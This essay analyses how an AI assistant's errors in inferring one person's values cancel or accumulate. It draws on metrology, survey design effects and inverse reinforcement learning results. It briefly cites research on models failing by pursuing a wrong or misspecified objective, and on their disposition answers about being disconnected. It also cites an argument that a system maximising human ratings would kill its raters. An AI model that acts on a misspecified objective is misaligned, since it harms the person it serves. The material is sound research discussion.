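# Correlated and independent errors in an AI assistant's inferences about one person's values

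## What counts as an error about a person's values, and how errors combine

An AI assistant that acts for someone has to guess what that person cares about, and how much. When it books a flight, it may assume that saving an hour is worth a higher fare. When it answers an invitation, it may assume that the person would rather be polite than have Saturday free. Each of these guesses is a *value inference*, an estimate of the person's values that the assistant uses to decide for them. An assistant in daily use makes a great many of these inferences about the same person. Most are small, and nobody checks them one by one.

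Some of an AI assistant's inferences about a person's values will be wrong, and their combined effect depends on how the errors are related. Unrelated errors may mostly cancel over a year, as overestimates offset underestimates. But if one misreading of the person enters every decision, the errors all go in the same direction and add up. One could argue that the second situation is still better, because an error with a single source is easier to find and correct. Deciding between these views requires a fairly exact definition of an error and some elementary statistics of sums. Most of the statistics comes from metrology (the science of measurement) and survey sampling, where the same problem arose long before AI.

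In an example with invented numbers, an assistant books travel for a woman who values an hour saved at $40, but it acts as if she valued it at $46. These values are exchange rates between time and money, so a nonstop flight that saves two hours is worth up to $80 extra to her, but the assistant will pay up to $92 extra for it.

### Wrong compared with what?

An error needs a *reference value*, a standard against which the inference counts as wrong, and there is more than one candidate. Suppose an assistant infers that a woman would pay $46 to save an hour of travel. The flights she picked for herself last year imply $32 an hour. When asked directly, she says $50. After an evening comparing the fares and lost hours in her old itineraries, she settles on $40. Both the size and the sign of the error depend on the standard, since the assistant's figure is $14 too high by her choices, $4 too low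 by her stated view and $6 too high by her considered view.

None of the candidate standards is obviously right. Her choices also reflect what the booking site showed her, she gave her stated view without thinking about it, and the evening she spent with the itineraries may have shaped the considered view it was meant to reveal. The reference value from here on is her considered view, but the arithmetic below works the same way for any other standard applied consistently.

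Her considered view will itself vary a little. She might settle on $37 one evening and $43 on another, with nothing in her life having changed. The same difficulty arises in measuring ordinary objects. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the guide to measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), discusses the thickness of a sheet of material at a specified temperature. This definition doesn't specify where on the sheet to measure, so a micrometer placed elsewhere would find a different thickness that satisfies it equally well. This leaves a minimum uncertainty that only a fuller definition can reduce, however good the instrument. JCGM's vocabulary of metrology calls it "definitional uncertainty".

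The woman's range is $37 to $43, so $46 is too high, but the error could be anywhere from $3 to $9. An assistant that acted on $41 would not be wrong in any sense she could confirm. Defining the reference value as her average over many such evenings would make it more precise, but she might not accept that definition.

The nearest figure for how inconsistent people are about such things comes from forecasts rather than valuations, so it may not carry over. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book on inconsistent judgment, reports that when software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their answers differed by 71% on average. Even someone a quarter as inconsistent about the worth of an hour would give answers about 18% apart on two evenings, which is more than the assistant's $6 error, or 15%.

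Some of what looks like inconsistency may be sensible. An hour could be worth $60 to her on the way home to her children and $25 at the start of a holiday. The remedy for the metal sheet, specifying the quantity more precisely, works here. How precisely depends on the accuracy needed. JCGM notes that measuring a one-metre steel bar to the micrometre requires a stated temperature, but measuring it to the millimetre does not. If the reference value differs from trip to trip, an assistant that applies one figure to every trip will overestimate on some and underestimate on others.

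### Three parts of one error

Number her bookings from 1 to n. The error in booking i is the figure that the assistant acted on minus the reference value, and it has three parts:

eᵢ = s + dᵢ + rᵢ

The *shared error* s has the same direction and size in all of her bookings. The *decision-specific error* dᵢ recurs whenever the assistant is given the same booking, but its direction varies between bookings. The *run-to-run error* rᵢ changes when the same model is given the same booking again, because language models usually generate output partly at random.

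Suppose the assistant handles her Monday flight to Denver many times, starting fresh each time, and the average of the figures it acts on is $50. The average is $42 for her Friday flight home and $46 across all her bookings. If the reference value is $40 throughout, s is +$6, and d is +$4 for the Monday flight and −$4 for the Friday flight. If the Monday figure is $53 on one run, r for that run is +$3.

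Rerunning one booking cannot separate all of these. A thousand reruns of the Monday flight would settle on $50, an error of $10, but would not show that $4 of it belongs to that flight alone. JCGM similarly warns laboratories that if the quantity of interest is a property of a material, repeated readings on one specimen are not independent repetitions, and the analyst has to add in the variation among specimens. To find s, one needs a range of different bookings, and they should be hers, since s is an average over the decisions she actually faces and could shift if she began to travel differently.

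The run-to-run part is the easiest to observe because measuring it requires no reference value. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, which shows how scattered the holes are but not where the bull's-eye is. We can measure how much the assistant's figure varies between reruns without deciding whether her hour is worth $32, $40 or $50, but we cannot measure s without deciding that.

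### What "bias" refers to

A bias is an average error, and people average over different things, so calling s the bias and the rest noise would be ambiguous.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide the errors of language models into bias and variance. They hold the model fixed and, in most of their experiments, sample each question at least 30 times. Variance is the inconsistency of the model's answers to one question, and bias is how far its average answer lies from the target. By this definition, the bias on the Monday flight is $10, the sum of s and d, and only r counts as variance. A finding that a model's errors are mostly variance therefore limits the combined size of s and d. A finding that they are mostly bias doesn't show how much of that bias is s. Hägele and colleagues note that researchers in the classical statistical literature instead retrain the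 model and average over the retrained versions.

A developer who tests the assistant on a million travellers might find that its errors about the value of an hour average out to zero, with an estimate $6 too high for this woman and $6 too low for another traveller. Her error is noise in the developer's statistics, but it is the same in every one of her bookings, and the other travellers' errors do nothing to offset it.

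*How noisy is your company*, in the magazine strategy+business, lists the kinds of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish in human judges: differences between judges in their average severity ("level noise"), differences in how they respond to specific cases ("pattern noise"), and differences in one judge from day to day ("occasion noise"). These closely parallel s, d and r. Level noise is noise to whoever runs the court system, but a defendant who came before the same harsh judge every time would experience that judge's severity as fixed. JCGM notes more generally that a "random" component in one measurement may become a "systematic" one in another measurement that uses the first result as an input, so it avoids using the two words to classify uncertainties.

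Her s can also have more than one source. Part of it may be the *model default*, which is what the model assumes about a person when it has little evidence about them. That part would show up in an average over all users. The rest may come from misreading something that she in particular did or said. The errors in her bookings add up the same way in either case.

### From one error to a total

Within a single booking, it hardly matters whether an error comes from bias or noise. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman explains that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose one assistant's estimates are always $6 too high, while another's are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of $6. Both have a mean squared error of 36, so a test that scored bookings one at a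 time would rank them equal.

Over 100 bookings, with one hour at stake in each, the first assistant has overvalued her time by $600. The second one's total will typically land within about $60 of zero, on either side. In general,

e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ = n·s + (the sum of all the dᵢ + rᵢ)

The first term grows in proportion to n. The second grows more slowly because positive and negative errors partly offset each other. If the errors dᵢ + rᵢ are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their variances (squared standard deviations) add, so the second term has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. Because the total is signed, an error in one direction can offset an error in the other, and whether it should depends on how the decisions affect her.

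The two terms are equal when n·s = σ√n, that is, at

n = (σ/s)²

If s is a tenth of σ, the crossover comes at 100 decisions. With a scatter of $12, s is $1.20 an hour, too small to notice in a single booking. Over 25 bookings, the shared part comes to $30 and the random part to about $60. At 100 bookings both are $120, and at 400 the shared part is $480 and the random part $240. With the original shared error of $6 and the same scatter, the crossover comes at the fourth booking.

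Dividing the total error by n gives the average error, which is s plus a random part of size σ/√n. More bookings shrink the random part but do not change s.

The √n rule assumes that the bookings are all different decisions, which is doubtful for real travellers. When a decision is repeated, its decision-specific error is repeated too. If the 100 bookings are ten routes flown ten times each, d is the same for every booking on a route, so only errors on different routes can offset one another. The total of d then has a standard deviation about 32 times that of a single dᵢ, compared with 10 times for 100 different bookings. Run-to-run error still follows the √n rule, because it is new on every run.

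### Why an unknown constant appears as correlation

The calculation above treated s as a known number, but anyone who knew it would presumably subtract it. JCGM considers this kind of offset, which has an unknown but fixed value that is the same for every determination by a given method. Some had argued that such an offset is not random and needs separate treatment. JCGM still gives it a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each possible size is, given the available knowledge.

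One can do the same with s. Let its distribution have mean zero (one can subtract in advance whatever one expects in advance) and variance Var(s). One error now carries information about the others. If the assistant turns out to be $15 too high on her first booking, s is probably positive, and the second booking is probably too high as well. This is correlation, even though neither booking has any influence on the other. The covariance of any two errors equals Var(s), because s is the only ingredient that they have in common. Dividing by the variance of a single error gives the *error correlation*:

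ρ = Var(s) / [Var(s) + Var(d) + Var(r)]

ρ is the fraction of the total error variance that one person's decisions have in common. *Bayesian Analysis of Repeated Measurements Affected by a Systematic Error* (Carobbi and Pennecchi, 2015) models repeated instrument readings in this way, with the covariance between any two readings equal to the squared uncertainty of the systematic effect common to all of them.

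The correlation reflects an observer's ignorance of s as much as it reflects the assistant. If the observer learns s, the remaining errors are independent. "A constant error of unknown size" and "correlated errors" therefore describe the same situation. JCGM has the same result for a thermometer used in two measurements. The two results are correlated, but the correlation disappears once the analyst enters the thermometer's calibration as a separate quantity.

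The correlation ρ depends on the size of the shared error relative to the scatter. In another of JCGM's examples, a laboratory calibrates several resistors against one standard resistor. If each comparison is as uncertain as the standard, any two calibrated resistors have a correlation of 0.5. If the comparisons are ten times more precise, the correlation is 0.99. The formula above gives both results, with the standard's error in place of s. For the assistant, a shared error that is typically a third the size of the scatter gives ρ = 0.1.

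### The effective number of decisions

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs, with each pair counted twice. With n decisions, this gives n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Here σ² is still the variance of a single error, but it now includes the uncertainty about s.

Var(total) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the bracket the *design effect*. It matters to them because interviewing many people in one district is cheaper than interviewing the same number across a country, but neighbours tend to resemble each other. Maurice Kendall derives it in his foreword to *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, by Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975), and notes that n people from a cluster do not give n times the information of one. In an example of Kish and colleagues, a cluster of 50 people with a correlation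 of 0.10 has a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.10 = 5.9, so the 50 interviews give about as much information as 50/5.9, or 8.5, independent ones.

The same division gives the *effective number of decisions*, which is how many independent decisions would average out error as well as the n correlated ones do:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 100 decisions whose errors each have standard deviation σ = 1 and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.1, the variance of the total error is 100 × (1 + 9.9) = 1,090, and its standard deviation is about 33. The standard deviation would be 10 if the errors were independent and 100 if they were fully shared. The effective number of independent errors is 100/10.9, or about 9.

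| Decisions | Standard deviation of the total, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 318 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

The shared part contributes 1,000 of the 1,090 units of variance, although it makes up only a tenth of the variance in any one decision. A modest ρ is easy to underrate because a correlation of 0.1 is barely visible between two decisions.

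The last column of the table also stops growing. When n is large, 1 + (n − 1)ρ is close to nρ, so the effective number approaches 1/ρ, here 10, and never exceeds it. A thousand bookings average out her assistant's errors about as well as ten bookings with independent errors would. This ceiling is one more than the earlier crossover, which comes at nine decisions. At ρ = 0.1 the scatter has nine times the variance of the shared part, so a shared error of typical size takes nine decisions to overtake it.

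Treating correlated errors as independent is a common mistake in laboratories too. JCGM describes ten 1,000-ohm resistors in series, each calibrated with negligible comparison error against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Their total resistance has an uncertainty of 1 ohm. The formula for independent quantities gives 0.32 ohm, which JCGM marks as incorrect because it ignores the shared standard.

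So far, every decision has had the same weight. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) makes the same assumptions (one variance for every observation, one covariance for any two in the same cluster) but allows the weights to differ. If 10 of the woman's 100 bookings each have ten times as much at stake as each of the other 90, the effective number with independent errors falls from 100 to about 33, because a few large bookings dominate the total. At ρ = 0.1 it falls only from 9.2 to 7.9, because the shared error had already removed most of the benefit of having many decisions.

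ρ also varies among one person's values. Kish and colleagues found that it could differ by factors of 100 between variables in the same survey. Estimating its size for an AI assistant requires data on models, since correlations between neighbours' answers don't show how large it is there, but it is likely to vary in a similar way across a person's values. An assistant could misjudge the worth of this woman's time in the same way on every trip but make varied mistakes about her taste in hotels. Its bookings would then have a much smaller effective number for time than for hotels.

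## The case that the errors mostly cancel or stay small

An assistant's wrong guesses might matter little for either of two reasons. If the error correlation ρ is close to zero, the errors offset one another and the average error shrinks as the number of decisions grows. If ρ is larger but the shared error is tiny, the total error grows with every decision but stays a small fraction of the value at stake. Suppose the assistant values the traveller's hour at $40.60 instead of $40. After 400 hours it has overvalued her time by $240, which is 1.5% of the $16,000 those hours are worth to her. The percentage is the same after 4,000 hours.

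The case for this view draws on several works, few of which state it outright. Some are about science questions or a video game about landing a spacecraft. The argument is that much of a language model's error is random, that building a profile from many observations filters out occasional misreadings, and that a nearly correct model of how someone behaves gives nearly correct estimates of what she values.

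### How much of the error is random

Hägele and colleagues, whose division of error into bias and variance appeared earlier, wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being inconsistent. Their measure is *error-incoherence*, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ varianceᵢ / Σ (biasᵢ² + varianceᵢ)

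The sums run over the questions i in a test. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of 0, and a model whose answers vary but are right on average has an error-incoherence of 1. Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can rise while the model's error falls.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They gave the models graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, software bugs to fix, and questions about the models' own dispositions. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every sample, but Hägele and colleagues chose that example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

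The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each science question at the median length, the longer answers were much more incoherent than the shorter ones and about equally accurate. The pattern is therefore probably not only a result of hard questions drawing longer reasoning.

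Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a toy experiment, small networks learned to imitate an optimisation procedure (a method for stepping towards the lowest point of a function). As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. If that pattern held generally, it would support the optimistic case, because models would learn the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

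Random error is also the easiest kind to remove. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to the same science question in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias did not change. They note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because one usually can't undo an action and try again. This is less of a problem for a value inference, because the assistant can estimate the worth of an hour 16 times before it buys anything. Averaging those estimates cuts the standard deviation of the run-to-run error r to a quarter. This lowers the total error but raises ρ, because r appears only in the denominator of ρ.

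It is less clear how much of this applies to a person's values. Hägele and colleagues measured bias against target answers, none of which was a user's values. They also found the least incoherence when reasoning was short, and routine guesses about flights need little reasoning. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they gave the models several different sets of worked examples and counted any resulting change in the answer as variance. A personal assistant might instead read much the same notes about its user before every decision, and an error caused by those notes would then not vary.

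Hägele and colleagues have a related worry about the part of a model's bias that comes from a training objective that differs from what its designers intended. They believe their tasks had little of this bias, but that where the objective is badly specified, it would come to dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. "What this woman would want" is harder to specify than the correct answer to a science question.

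All of this counts against the optimist, but one limitation of the measure favors the optimist. Its bias includes both d and s, and squaring the bias discards its sign. Suppose two assistants each give the same answers on every rerun. One values her time $6 an hour too high on all of 100 different bookings, each with an hour at stake. The other is $6 too high on 50 of them and $6 too low on the other 50. Both have a squared bias of 36 on every booking and an error-incoherence of 0, yet the first overvalues her time by $600 in total, while the second's errors cancel. So the optimist could still be right even if errors were found to be mostly bias. The science questions can't show whether biases cancel, because a wrong answer about a protein and a wrong answer about a star have no common direction.

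### Persistent errors that point different ways

To find out whether persistent errors share a direction, we have to split them further. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) does this for seven current models, although for probability judgments rather than values. In one type of item, the model reads reports about a claim, along with the track records of their sources. It then answers several questions in separate calls: how likely the claim is to be true, how likely it is that a particular source is careful, and how likely the claim would be if that source were careful or careless.

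If a model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, and gives the claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if not, then to be consistent it should put the claim at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% when asked directly. Potash measures the gap between the direct answer and the implied one in log-odds (a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%). The models answered three wordings of some items. Variation in the gap between wordings is noise. The gap that persists across wordings has two parts, a lean common to all items and a spread of individual items around it. Noise, spread and lean correspond roughly to r, d and s.

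| Model | Rewording noise | Item-specific spread | Shared lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.26 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 | +0.14 |

Noise is the largest part of the error in every model. Four models (GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku) also have clear persistent gaps, which rerunning can't fix. These gaps mostly differ from one question to the next, about as an optimist would predict, and the lean accounts for no more than a sixth of their mean square.

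Still, a small lean adds up over many decisions. With these figures, and with noise and spread combined as σ, the earlier crossover formula, (σ/s)², gives about 25 items for DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Beyond that, the lean would typically contribute more to the total than noise and spread combined, and an assistant in daily use could make 25 decisions in a week. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 the crossover would come much later, but with only 83 instances it is hard to distinguish a lean of 0.01 from none.

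The size of the lean also depends on which items are averaged. Gemini's is −0.11 overall but −0.32 on claims that combine several sub-claims and come with purely verbal evidence. One person's bookings resemble each other far more than the items in a varied test do, so part of the item-specific spread in the test could be a shared error for her. The gap also compares a model only with itself, so a model that valued her time at $60 an hour in every context would be perfectly consistent but still $20 too high. Potash's work is a single-author preprint with small samples, so no single figure in it deserves much weight.

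### What a profile built from many observations filters out

Many assistants keep a *user profile*, notes about a person that the assistant reads before later decisions. One might expect a profile based on hundreds of observations to be more accurate than any single one of them. *RGMem* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that works on this principle. It stores individual facts from conversations but generalises from them only when enough have accumulated.

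The RGMem paper traces one false fact through the system. A language model extracts six facts from a conversation about travel. Five are correct: the user has booked a summer flight to London, wants a central hotel, plans to visit the British Museum, has a ticket for a West End musical and would like to try afternoon tea. The model invented the sixth, that the user wants a romantic weekend in Paris. RGMem summarises a topic once it has three mentions. The flight, the hotel and the museum all belong to the London trip, so they produce a summary, while Paris has only one mention and does not. The six facts together then reach a second threshold, and the system writes a general description of the user as a traveller. To write it, the language model identifies what the facts have in common and drops Paris as an outlier.

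The description kept the musical and the afternoon tea, which also had only one mention each, because they fitted the London theme. So the filter checks whether a fact agrees with the others, which only indirectly tests whether it is true. If the user really had wanted a weekend in Paris, the description would probably still have left it out.

A single worked case doesn't show how often the filter succeeds, but Tian and colleagues also tested it on a fifth of PersonaMem, a benchmark of long dialogues in which users' preferences change. The system gave 65% correct answers when it waited for three mentions, against 54% when it updated its summaries after every new observation. This supports waiting for corroboration, though the scores don't show which errors the threshold removed.

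Their mathematical argument explicitly assumes that a trait has two possible values and that each observation independently indicates the right one more than half the time. The majority of a large enough number of observations is then more informative about the trait than any single observation. If each observation is wrong 20% of the time, for instance, the majority of 11 is wrong only about 1% of the time.

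This result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the assistant misreads all the observations in the same way, and that independent mistakes bring the error rate for each observation back up to 20%. The majority of 11 is then wrong about 10% of the time, and so is the majority of 1,000. The traveller, for example, might book nonstop flights because her employer pays for them. An assistant that takes each of her three bookings as evidence that she would pay a lot to save an hour makes the same mistake three times. That is enough to meet RGMem's threshold, so the mistake enters the profile as a well-supported fact.

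Filtering can also miss real changes in a person's preferences, because the first sign of a new preference looks much like a stray error. Tian and colleagues give the example of a user with dozens of strength-training sessions on record who hurts his back and switches to gentle rehabilitation exercises. A system that keeps one summary tends to average out the injury. RGMem therefore stores conflicting recent evidence separately from the dominant pattern. It correctly answered 74% of questions about users' latest preferences with this feature and 53% without it.

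Slow changes are harder to detect. In another test, a user's preferences began to drift after turn 763 of a dialogue, but the top-level profile barely changed until turn 1,157. For nearly 400 turns, an assistant relying on that profile alone would have been out of date in the same direction.

### From a nearly correct model of a person to nearly correct values

The remaining argument is that the shared error stays small. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer what someone wants from what they do. This inference requires a model of how people act on their goals, and the usual model assumes that they choose better options more often, with some random mistakes. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no such model will ever be completely free of error. The argument therefore holds only if small errors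 in the model produce only small errors in the inferred values.

An early result of this kind is due to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For a single value with true size θ and inferred size θ̂, such as the worth of an hour, their bound is

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] ≤ (2/c) × D

The left side is the expected squared error. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's actual choice probabilities are from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations she meets. The constant c reflects how sharply the likelihood of her choices falls as one moves away from the best-fitting value. If she only ever chose between flights of nearly equal length, her choices would be weak evidence of what an hour is worth to her, so c would be small and the bound loose.

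The bound on the squared error is linear in D, so halving the error it allows requires cutting D to a quarter, and reducing that error from $6 to 60 cents requires cutting D by a factor of 100. The theorem can keep errors small but doesn't make them cancel, because the assistant would use the same θ̂ in every booking and any error in it would be shared.

The result assumes that a single set of values fits the person's choices best. It also assumes a condition called strong log-concavity, which makes c greater than zero. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as some value rises, it can't become attractive again as the value rises further. The condition is plausible for the worth of an hour, since a higher figure always favours the faster flight. But Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks it. As the reward for one goal increases from 0 to 10,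 moving up is the best first step when the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Hong and colleagues also prove that an almost accurate model of a person can lead to badly wrong inferences about her values when actions vary continuously, as with how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, one can construct a person who behaves as closely to the model's predictions as desired, yet the squared error in her inferred values exceeds half of the largest possible. This person deviates from the model only at the actions that the observer happened to see. For example, a traveller who hardly cares about time might have an irrational attraction to one particular fast flight, and that flight might be the only one in her record. They consider such cases contrived and unlikely in practice.

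Hong and colleagues' experiments give their argument limited support. In small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping off course or put too little weight on later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning to fly. Small departures from the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then collected flights from 10 real people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the assumed model moved closer to how these people flew, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. However, the researchers pooled the 10 people's flights to train one imitation of them, so this did not test inference about an individual.

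Later theoretical work has been less encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inference fails. Their analysis treated two sets of values as either equivalent or different, so it could not separate small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, added a measure of distance and criticised the one that Hong and colleagues had used. Under that earlier measure, someone who slightly prefers aisle seats is close to someone who slightly prefers window seats, but an assistant that confuses them will choose the wrong seat every time. Doubling every value produces a large distance even though it changes no ranking. Skalse and Abate also object that most real problems don't have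 a single best-fitting set of values, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity normally holds.

They measure the distance between two sets of values, which is zero exactly when both rank all courses of action the same way, and conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred values. Their standard is strict, since a model passes only if the inferred values stay close for every set of true values under consideration. A model could fail it and still work for most people. The experiments of Hong and colleagues are some evidence that this happens, but each experiment involved inferring only one number.

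## The case that one misreading adds up across decisions

The woman's bookings imply that an hour is worth $32 to her, but her considered view is $40. An assistant that learned only from her bookings would value her time at $8 an hour too little on every trip, and more bookings would not help, because they would also imply $32. People who expect errors to add up think many misreadings are like this. The assistant has to assume something about how a person's behaviour relates to her values, and a wrong assumption affects everything it learns from her.

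### Why the assistant needs a model of her mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolates the difficulty in the *easy goal inference problem*. In this problem, an assistant has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls the problem "easy" because it removes the usual limits on data and computing power, but he thinks it is still far from solved.

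Christiano's reason is that perfect predictions of the woman's behaviour would only let the assistant book what she would have booked anyway. This would save her some effort but repeat her mistakes. To do better than she does, the assistant has to decide which of her choices were mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". Researchers normally judge a model by how well it predicts, but that test can't show which bookings were mistakes, because a model can predict them equally well whichever ones it treats as mistakes.

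If the woman's mistakes were random, as the usual model of behaviour assumes, a long record of bookings would average them out. Christiano objects that people are not rational agents who make random errors. Someone who pays too much attention to the fare because it is the largest number on the screen will do so every time they book.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the human ratings that developers use to train AI models. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal, point 20 is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns to predict ratings can learn these regular errors, unlike random slips, which follow no pattern. The better it predicts the ratings, the more faithfully it reproduces the errors. Suppose that raters compare itineraries for trips that they will neither take nor pay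 for, and tend to prefer the shortest. A model that learned from them would start with too high an estimate of what an hour is worth. This estimate would be part of its model default, so it would affect the woman's first booking and, unless something corrected it, every later one.

Yudkowsky's own conclusion is much stronger. He thinks a system that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters. This depends on the system being extremely powerful, but systematic errors can add up in a weak system too.

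### Different values, same behaviour

It might seem that enough data would eventually show which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't show this. Suppose the woman takes a faster flight whenever it costs less than $32 extra for each hour saved. Her rule has several possible explanations:

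| What an hour is worth to her | How she chooses | Most she will pay to save an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $32 | Weighs fares and hours correctly | $32 |
| $40 | Treats each dollar of fare as $1.25 | $32 |
| $20 | Treats each hour of travel as 1.6 hours | $32 |

For every booking, all the explanations in the table predict the same choice. Random slips don't help distinguish them, because each explanation can include the same slips. But the explanations call for different decisions by the assistant. If she values her time at $40 an hour, a nonstop flight that saves two hours is worth an extra $70, because the saving is worth $80 to her. At $32 an hour, the saving is worth only $64, so the flight is a bad buy.

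*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, points out that theories that make identical predictions also keep the same relative probability whatever the data. An assistant that starts out thinking $32 is twice as likely as $40 will still think so after a thousand bookings.

In their general argument, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. The *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's complete behaviour, π, so further watching would add nothing. A pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

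Their first theorem states that every reward function R belongs to some planner-reward pair that fits the observed behaviour π. To prove this, choose a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no values. Whatever the assistant does, under some reward function its *regret* (how far it falls short of the best possible result) will be at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

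Preferring simpler theories, which is how scientists usually dismiss absurd ones, does not rule out a planner that ignores what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair that fits can generate π, so none can be much simpler than π itself. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because a short program can build them from π. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and at any moment wants only to do exactly what she is doing. In a third, she always does what she least wants.

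An assistant can't even tell from simplicity whether she likes or dislikes something. If we start with the true pair of values and planner, reverse the sign of every value, and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives, the two reversals cancel. The behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

The realistic pair, though, is probably complicated. For instance, it would have to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the case is a conjecture. The rest relies on measuring program length in a "reasonable" computer language, because one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

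Asking the woman does not fully solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. She said $50 when asked directly, and the assistant has to decide how far to trust that. Her evening with the itineraries settles the question by the standard adopted here, but only because choosing that standard already meant deciding which of her answers to trust.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of them, because they constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. A language model has presumably learned many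 such assumptions from human writing, so it is unlikely to conclude that the woman enjoys delays. It could still easily confuse $32 with $40, because common sense doesn't help much in working out how much she overweights a fare.

### One wrong assumption in every inference

The wrong assumption can also be about which options she had, rather than about her psychology. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of error. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is cheaper and contains more peanuts, but its packaging is dull. The shopper notices only the expensive pack, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she considered both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

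Freedman and colleagues measured the damage by simulating people choosing a route across a grid with patches of lava. Each person picked the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the person's values from that choice while assuming a different set. The researchers tested 24 cases for each of five kinds of mismatch. The median regret, compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, was zero for every kind, so a mistake about the options often made no difference to what the robot did.

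But one kind of mismatch had a mean regret of 2.06, against 0.23 for the next worst, and a maximum of 24.7. In these cases, the person didn't have the best route, and the robot didn't know about some routes she did have. Her choice could then be the worst of the routes the robot thought she had. In one such case, the robot concluded that she wanted to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible, which was the opposite of what she wanted.

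Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mistakes about options do no harm on average. If the robot is as likely to mistake one set of options for another as the reverse, and the person would make the same choice from either, the expected regret is zero. This average is over many random combinations of real and assumed options, so opposite errors can cancel. But the woman may book every trip through the same company website, which puts slower flights on a second page she rarely opens. An assistant that doesn't know this makes the same mistake about her options every time, with no opposite mistakes to offset it.

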